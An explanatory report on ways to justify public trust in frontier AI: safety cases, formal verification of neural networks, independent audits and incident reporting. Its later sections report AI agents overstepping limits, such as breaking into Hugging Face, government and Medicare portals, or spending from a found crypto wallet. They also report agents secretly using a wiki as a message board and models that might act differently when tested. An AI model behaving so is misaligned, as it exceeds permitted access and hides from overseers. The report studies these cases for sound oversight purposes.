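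Another safeguard is to record doubts along with the reasons for dismissing them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes writing down the rationale, assumptions and possible effect of each doubt, or "defeater", so that a later reviewer can check the decision. It also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably weak objections that make an argument look stronger when its writer refutes them. A long list of dismissed doubts is therefore reassuring only if someone has checked that it includes the serious ones.

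Operators can also keep the argument up to date. UK offshore operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at set intervals and send the regulator a summary, as HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains. A frontier model may need a new review whenever its developer gives it new tools or trains it further. Reviewing DeepMind's argument for a single round of comments took about four months of one person's time, so a company that releases models every few months would struggle to fit in several rounds.

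Companies can now use AI to write safety cases quickly. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that such a safety case may read well even if nobody at the company understands it. They propose that the person who approves a release should have to explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and state what they do not understand. They illustrated the idea with a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers.

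### Evidence from the North Sea

The most direct evidence that safety cases reduce harm comes from offshore oil. HSE compared estimated risks before and after planned improvements at 13 installations, and found that expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. But the operators calculated these figures themselves, some of the work was still to be done, and companies had other reasons to improve after Piper Alpha. HSE thought the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. Compliance cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995.

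Acheampong and colleagues counted leaks of oil and gas, which can cause fires like the one on Piper Alpha. After accounting for the age, type and location of installations, they found that leaks fell by 3% to 4% a year between 1995 and 2011, a total drop of more than a third. But the decline was no longer statistically significant once they included the oil price. Every operator in the study also had to have a safety case, so there was no comparison group, and better technology could explain the whole trend.

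*Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes the evidence on safety cases across industries as inconclusive. Companies write safety cases so differently that researchers cannot easily tell whether a good result came from the argument, the people who wrote it, or the way the company was already run.

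## The case for mathematical proof

Even a well-argued safety case can rest on tests of a tiny fraction of the inputs a system will receive. For the most serious harms, such as a control system blacking out a whole country, some computer scientists want a mathematical proof that covers every input, including those nobody thought to test.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made the fullest case for mathematical proof. They argue that testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Someone tampering with a model can hide a trigger that is extremely hard to detect, and a capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

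They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, failures fell below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for better theory but a weaker one for proof, since bridge engineers still test their materials and add safety margins for what they cannot calculate.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

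Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

Suppose a company makes a program that controls an insulin pump. Its world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to food and insulin, with ranges for values that differ between patients. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls to a dangerous level. The verifier would check a proof that this holds for every patient within those ranges and every sensor reading. If nobody can prove this, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

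Even a flawless proof applies to the real patient only as far as the world model is right. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system will meet its specification for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes takes 1,000 steps in about three and a half days. If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee for that period is only 37%. For a 99% guarantee over a year, ε would have to be about one in ten million. By the 3/n rule for clean records, the company could show that ε is this small with about 31 million error-free steps, or 300 patients using the pump for a year. The company still has to take measurements, but the proof lets it measure how well it understands blood sugar instead of waiting for patients to collapse.

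### What a proof about a network looks like

A neural network consists of many small calculations such as

y = max(0, 2a − b)

where a and b are inputs and the function max(0, …), which engineers call a ReLU, replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0 and 0.2. The smallest possible value of 2a − b is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the largest is 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. Neither is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and y must lie between 0.6 and 1.2. Two subtractions have settled the matter for infinitely many pairs of inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

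This method runs into trouble when calculations share inputs. If the network also calculates z = max(0, a + b), which lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and outputs y − z, the two ranges alone suggest the output could be as low as 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. But y is 0.6 only when a is 0.4, and z is 0.8 only when a is 0.6, so the two cannot happen together. The output actually equals a − 2b, which never falls below zero. The calculated bound is correct but too loose, and in a large network this looseness accumulates from layer to layer until the bounds are too wide to prove anything useful.

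A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem. The first attempt cannot show that the output never falls below −0.1, but treating a from 0.4 to 0.5 and a from 0.5 to 0.6 as separate cases gives lower bounds of −0.1 and 0, which is enough. The verifier can also split on each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative. With 300 such ReLUs, it may have to check as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

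### ACAS Xu

The best-known early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its original version looked up advice in 2 gigabytes of tables. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a neural-network version needed only 3 megabytes, but someone then had to show that the networks gave safe advice between the points engineers had checked.

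Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Their verifier put off splitting for as long as it could, and often needed to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the rest fell into place. These are some of the results:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With another aircraft directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
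| With a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | False for 35 of 36 networks |
| With a large vertical gap, one network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time |
| With a large vertical gap and earlier advice of "weak left", one network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False |

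The last of these failures was a real fault, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining the network. The 35 failures in the third row arose because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable, so in effect the property needed correcting rather than the networks.

Whether two aircraft avoid a collision depends on how they move as well as on the advice a collision avoidance system gives. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) added a model of the aircraft's motion and proved that the advice and motion together were safe. The proof covered two simplified systems because some of the real ones were not public.

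### The largest networks so far

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days to settle, and the organisers of an annual competition now allow 116 seconds for each one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

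The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numerical settings that a network learns in training. The winner scored so high overall that it must have settled at least some of the 18 problems about this network. But each problem concerned small changes to a single picture, in some cases to a single pixel. A proof that such changes cannot make the network mistake a school bus for an ostrich in one photograph does not apply to other photographs.

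The competition's problems for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, used two image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers deliberately kept them shallow, and they classified only about 60% of pictures correctly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tackles language models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. One difficulty at that size is stopping the description of possible values from growing with every layer. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and today's frontier models are far larger.

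Proofs also cover only some of the test pictures when engineers train a network specifically to make proofs easier. One such network classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, but the winning tool could prove for only 66.0% of all the pictures that the answer would stay right if each colour value shifted by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand shifts of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

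Verifiers can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the competition's winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real computers round numbers. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

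### What AI's progress in proof changes

Until recently, people had to write proofs themselves, which was a practical reason to dismiss proof, but this is now much less of an obstacle. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI has also begun to build the verifiers. Two researchers used Anthropic's programming agent to write the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. They wrote it in two months, and it gave no incorrect answers.

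However, no prover can show that an unsafe network is safe, and more than a third of the competition's settled problems ended in a counterexample. Exact verification is also hard in principle. Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, into questions about networks. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed input breaks a property, but no known method always finds such an input, or rules one out, in a time that stays manageable as networks grow.

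Many computer scientists used to go further and assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with their size. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Nobody can now cite the hypothesis to argue that network verification must take exponential time, but the refutation doesn't provide a fast verifier. The problem is still NP-complete, and translating a large network into a logic puzzle can make it so much bigger that a faster way of solving puzzles doesn't help.

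AI may contribute more by finding certificates, which are hard to discover but fairly easy to check. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number always falls as the system runs, the system must settle down, much as a marble that keeps losing height must come to rest at the bottom of a bowl. An AI can search for a Lyapunov function for a power grid's controller, and a small, trusted program can check the result. If the AI makes a mistake, the check fails and no one is hurt.

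### A true proof and an injured patient

Suppose a company proves that its insulin pump is safe, but its engineers left exercise, which lowers blood sugar, out of the world model. A patient goes for a long run and collapses, even though every line of the proof is correct.

The engineers could add exercise to the list, but critics of proof doubt that anyone could finish such a list for a system that talks to millions of people. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it, what else they know and what happens next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, but they warn against replacing it with something easier to measure, because a system that optimises strongly for the substitute may find ways to satisfy it while people still get hurt. In one of their examples, an AI system that diagnoses diseases, the world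 model includes "a model of the human body", which would be very hard to build.

The ACAS Xu results suggest that critics have a point even about small systems. Experts wrote ten properties for networks with five inputs, and one did not describe what they wanted.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. For human behaviour, they suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case, without predicting what the person will do. That works when the list is short. But if a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, engineers cannot guarantee that a moving car will miss her, so they must either exclude some behaviour from the list or keep the car parked.

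They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because the system's knowledge might exist only as billions of numbers that nobody can audit. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) also reviews the research on such models and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish their safety, since errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

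The best reply from proponents of proof is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least has them written down. A critic can read the pump's equations and ask whether they account for exercise. But a safety case also has its assumptions written down, and a proof then becomes one strong piece of evidence within a larger argument, which somebody still has to challenge.

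### Proving smaller things

Proof is much more convincing when the property being proved is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Neither proof requires a definition of harm. The synthesiser's maker needs only a list of forbidden sequences, though a dangerous sequence missing from the list would get through.

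Engineers can also prove things about the ordinary software around a model. An office agent that deletes client records to free disk space can only do so if the operating system allows it. If engineers prove that the agent's process can never write to those files, they don't need to understand the agent's network to rule out the deletion. seL4, the small core of an operating system, has a proof of this general kind. Ammann reports that in a US military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. However, attackers have broken into other verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

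Filters are harder to verify. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involved small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The designers generated many rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn them into lists of numbers, and drew a box around the results. A verifier can prove that the filter classifies every point in the box the same way. But the language model is unverified, and a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. For large networks, a statistical certificate of the kind Levy and Perl propose is often more realistic, though it means accepting a small failure rate.

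The largest public investment in proof, a programme started in 2024 by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved in this narrower direction. ARIA set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers". By May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, considered timely international agreement less likely and had turned to making society more resilient.

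ARIA (2025) also cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because it expected many of the abilities it needed to "come online soon by default". It redirected the £18 million to tools that let AI agents write and check proofs, and dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and includes £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove widely used software and hardware secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

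Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to read carefully. Someone must also confirm that a proof applies to the system in use and not an earlier version.

One of ARIA's projects aims to contain AI agents. A proof of containment could help prevent another escape like that of OpenAI's models in July 2026, if it covers whatever weakness the next model finds. It would not stop an agent from giving a patient bad advice through a channel it is allowed to use.

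## The case for independent audit

Anyone with the right software can check a published proof, but only the developer knows whether the proof describes the system being sold. Outsiders also have to trust the developer on test results and safety cases, since it chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it benefits if they look good. Supporters of independent audit conclude that a developer's own evidence cannot by itself justify public confidence.

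A company can mislead people without publishing a single false number. By the 3/n rule, 100 conversations without dangerous advice show with 95% confidence that a chatbot gives such advice less than 3% of the time. But suppose the company ran ten tests of 100 conversations each and published only the best one. If the true rate is 3%, the chance that at least one of the ten tests is perfect is

1 − (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 39%

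compared with about 5% for a single test. The published result would be accurate but very weak evidence, and readers could not tell because they would not know about the other nine tests.

Employees may also find it hard to speak up. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX in their January 2026 proposal for auditing AI companies. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. The Boeing employees who acted on the regulator's behalf probably knew the aircraft better than any outsider, but in surveys 39% of them reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

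### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to verify a frontier AI company's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards, using information the public cannot see. They would audit the company as a whole because an accurate report on one product can still mislead. A public chatbot may have good filters while the company's engineers use an unfiltered version that can change important internal systems. The break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test, so even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger.

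A model can also become more dangerous without changing, for example when the company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter. A thief who copies the model can run it without the company's safeguards.

The auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and management as well as software. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, but last month's usage records cover only 90,000 of them. The company could have used the other 10,000 to train a model without telling the auditors. To check management, an auditor might read the records of a release decision and interview the people who made it, to see whether they followed the company's safety policy or waived it to meet a deadline.

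Auditors need much more access than a customer has. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of how the model produced them, such as its written reasoning, and "white-box" access lets the auditor inspect the whole network. Auditors may also need a version without safeguards, because a filter that blocks a dangerous answer can hide that the model could give it. Under the proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

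### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to tell outsiders how much they can conclude from a favourable report.

| Level | Time and access | What an outsider can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks; black-box tests of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no obvious dangers or missing safeguards | Abilities that only expert testers could bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
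| 2 | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records and interviews across the company | The company followed its safety procedures in the areas the auditor sampled, and its test results hold up when repeated | Problems elsewhere; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years of continuous monitoring; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company's account of its risks is very likely to be true, and it has no major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
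| 4 | Continuous checks by separate teams, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | The company's account holds up even if it is actively trying to cheat | New methods of evasion; compromised chips; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

Level 1 is the best current practice, although some other industries would not call it an audit. The proposal recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. In January 2026 the authors thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

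By one very rough estimate, an independent audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

At the first two levels, auditors assume that the company is not deceiving them. Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how badly that assumption can fail. By 2015 Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test from clues such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test, but some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

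Official laboratories measured emissions from Volkswagen's cars correctly, but only under conditions the cars' software could recognise. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagen models far exceeded the emissions limit. The researchers had no access to the software, so they could not say why. Volkswagen offered innocent explanations for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after US regulators threatened not to approve the following year's models.

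The case only partly supports the demand for deep access. An auditor who could read the engine software might have found the trick much sooner, but the people who exposed it had no inside access. They succeeded because they tested the cars in ordinary use, and the company confessed because a regulator could block its sales. An AI auditor with excellent access might achieve less than they did if it had no realistic tests or if a negative report had no consequences for the developer.

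An AI model may learn during training to behave differently in tests, without anyone programming it to cheat. An honest company could then pass an audit and still release an unsafe system. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will eventually have to rule out deception by machines as well as by people.

### When the audited company pays

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will "act like financial accounting firms". Financial auditors have shown that outsiders can examine a company's secrets without leaking them, and investors rely on their reports every day. But the companies they audit usually choose and pay them, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

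Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen would have risked both fees by reporting the fraud, and it was also checking work it had helped to design. Congress responded by restricting such consulting and creating a board to inspect auditors. The board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors completing checklists but missing larger problems. The public also tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

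Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, make them disclose other financial ties, and require a waiting period before people move between auditor and client. Auditors' pay could not depend on their findings. But an auditor may still soften a report to win next year's contract. In finance, a client who provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. An AI auditor would struggle to stay below that threshold, since even six equal clients would each provide about 17%.

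Someone else could pay instead, such as a regulator, an industry-wide fund or insurers. The proposal leaves the choice open because there is little evidence on which works best, but the available evidence looks encouraging. Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Frontier models are much harder to measure than factory pollution, but their auditors face the same temptation to please a client.

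The people who recommend audits have interests too. Several of the January proposal's authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, and would probably gain from a larger market for those services.

### Outside testing at the end of 2026

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some frontier models before release, and developers have fixed safety problems that these bodies found. In a June 2026 order, President Trump asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The testing framework was confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Secret tests may well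 make a model safer, but they give the public little reason for confidence.

Non-profits have published more. In 2025 METR, which tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. METR saw evaluation results, information about how people used the models, and descriptions of the safeguards. It also read the unredacted report, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic had good reasons for the redactions. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

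Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. METR worked largely from evidence that Anthropic produced, and an auditor at that level cannot establish whether staff follow written procedures or whether the company has undisclosed systems. Other assessments had similar limits. METR's analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on OpenAI's private statements about its plans, which an outsider can hardly check.

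The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessment and has published an initial set of voluntary best practices. A group of evaluators has separately issued AEF-1, a voluntary standard that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

Six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December but set no deadline for the audits to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is right. Under the accord, one company could commission a thorough investigation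 and another a brief review by its own consultants, and both could say they had hired an auditor.

Legal requirements for independent audits are still limited. Notified bodies assess some high-risk products in the EU, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must get outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. California passed two laws in September that regulate auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), one sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations. The other requires a state register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association warned that California was creating its own rules before international standards were ready.

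The UK has concentrated on building a profession of AI auditors. In a September 2025 roadmap, the government proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, as steps towards professional certification. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

International promises are weaker than some governments wanted. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The six countries and ten companies that signed the Paris Call on 9 November promised outside testing only "where appropriate", so a company could decide that testing was inappropriate for its riskiest model without breaking its promise. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth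 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Few auditors, weak standards and secrets

At the start of 2026, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI for deception, had 15 to 20. If governments required audits of every company tomorrow, many auditors would be inexperienced or rushed. Brundage and colleagues reply that product-testing laboratories grew once companies needed them, and suggest training academic researchers to work on audits part-time. But those laboratories took decades to develop, and the six companies in the White House accord have three months to find auditors.

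Weak standards are a more serious problem, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its policy even if the policy is poor. The proposal would also have auditors compare companies with the law and industry best practice, but it acknowledges that nobody has agreed on detailed criteria. An independent auditor also has no better way than the developer to show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. Even a level 4 audit could only confirm that a company had described its risks honestly, and the public might still find those risks unacceptable.

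Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, since a leaked model could help criminals as well as competitors. Other industries let a few vetted people read confidential documents in a secure room. Researchers are also developing ways for a company to prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a system that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but only on small models that were not in public use. Secrecy limits what the public learns from an audit, because most people will see only a summary and have to trust whoever wrote it.

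### Reports that go out of date

Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Some developers have updated a model while outsiders were still testing it, which made the earlier results useless.

Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that state which model, safeguards and uses they cover, and that lapse automatically when any of these changes significantly. Auditors would review a company's management perhaps once a year and each major release as it happened, and would use software to check the fastest-changing parts of a system continuously. This is sensible, but nobody has agreed how large a change should cancel a certificate. If only a major release cancelled it, an agent certified without access to a hospital's patient records could later be given that access and keep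 its certificate.

Outsiders also need a way to notice changes the company does not announce. Some tools compare a model's answers over time to detect whether the developer has replaced it. Researchers have done little work on whether such tools can reliably detect smaller changes, such as new hidden instructions or a different safety filter.

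## The case for reporting, compensation and insurance

Some dangerous changes will get past both the maker and the auditor. People who assume this argue that the public can still reasonably accept AI systems if somebody notices each harm quickly, corrects its cause and pays the people it hurt. The 2019 European guidelines lend this view some support, describing the knowledge that redress is possible as "key to ensure trust".

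Shoppers keep using bank cards, even though thieves often steal card numbers, because the bank will usually refund the loss. Having to pay refunds also gives the bank a reason to look for fraud, so compensation helps with prevention. But compensation can't undo an injury such as a broken hip the way a refund replaces stolen money.

### Who has to report what

Suppose a program that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack too low on the list, and the caller dies. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the program's maker must tell the market surveillance authority in the country where the death occurred as soon as it suspects a causal link, and no later than 10 days after learning of the death. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

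The maker can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, but it must tell the authority before altering the program in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the European Commission immediately.

Makers of systems for the listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, will probably have little to report until the postponed high-risk rules apply to them in December 2027.

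Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, their deadlines include five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also focus on frontier developers.

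| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The maker | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious infrastructure disruption | No duty to publish reports |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish reports |
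| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to start in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A yearly report from that office |

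California's law covers a narrow set of events. A "critical safety incident" involves death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A case in which a chatbot gave one person dangerous medical advice would almost certainly not qualify.

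The European Commission lists public trust among the aims of Article 73. But a person deciding whether to trust a system usually won't see the reports about it, and has to trust the regulator to act on them.

### What pilots report

Aviation now has a better arrangement for near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

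NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. A pilot who descends too early can describe the mistake to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the report to a public database. The aviation regulator does not punish pilots for accidental violations they report within 10 days, unless a crime or an accident was involved. NASA has no power to fine anyone, so pilots have little reason to hide things from it.

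AI developers could copy aviation's confidential reporting and public database. But confidential reporting only helps if someone notices the problem. A pilot usually notices a near miss, while an AI agent may misbehave during one of millions of test runs that no human reads.

### OpenAI's nineteen cases

OpenAI provided the main test of voluntary reporting in 2026. It set up a disclosure page after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, but said nothing for weeks about its agents' use of a German wiki as a message board, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to others it had already shared, and that the AI community had no "clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. There was no clear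 standard, but OpenAI could have told the public about the episode without one.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company published six more cases in mid-September and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026).

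By mid-October the page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June, and that OpenAI took months to notice them or make them public. In one case, an agent came across a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and spent money from it without permission. In another, which OpenAI marked "critical", an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

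These reports contain more than a regulator's yearly total would, because they describe the agents' written reasoning. The agent with the wallet questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep such information for investigators because it can help them find the cause.

The hospital case also exposed a fault in OpenAI's checks. A second AI model, which graded the agent's work, did not consistently mark the break-in as a problem, and an agent that gets good grades for cheating may learn to cheat more. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. If so, the public got part of what supporters of reporting promise, since the company found a cause and made changes. However, outsiders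 have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of this.

### Eighty-three days

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards, and it had already tried and failed to get data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

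OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

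The delay from breach to email was therefore 83 days, of which up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach and at least 29 afterwards. A legal deadline would have shortened only the second part, because the European and Californian limits run from when a company learns of an incident. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under such limits, a company that monitors its agents poorly has longer after a breach to report it than one that detects the breach immediately.

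The known damage from the breach was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor. The breach probably fell outside California's law, which was already in force, because it did so little known damage. The same behaviour on a more sensitive website could have exposed people's medical histories, so the breach was still a useful warning.

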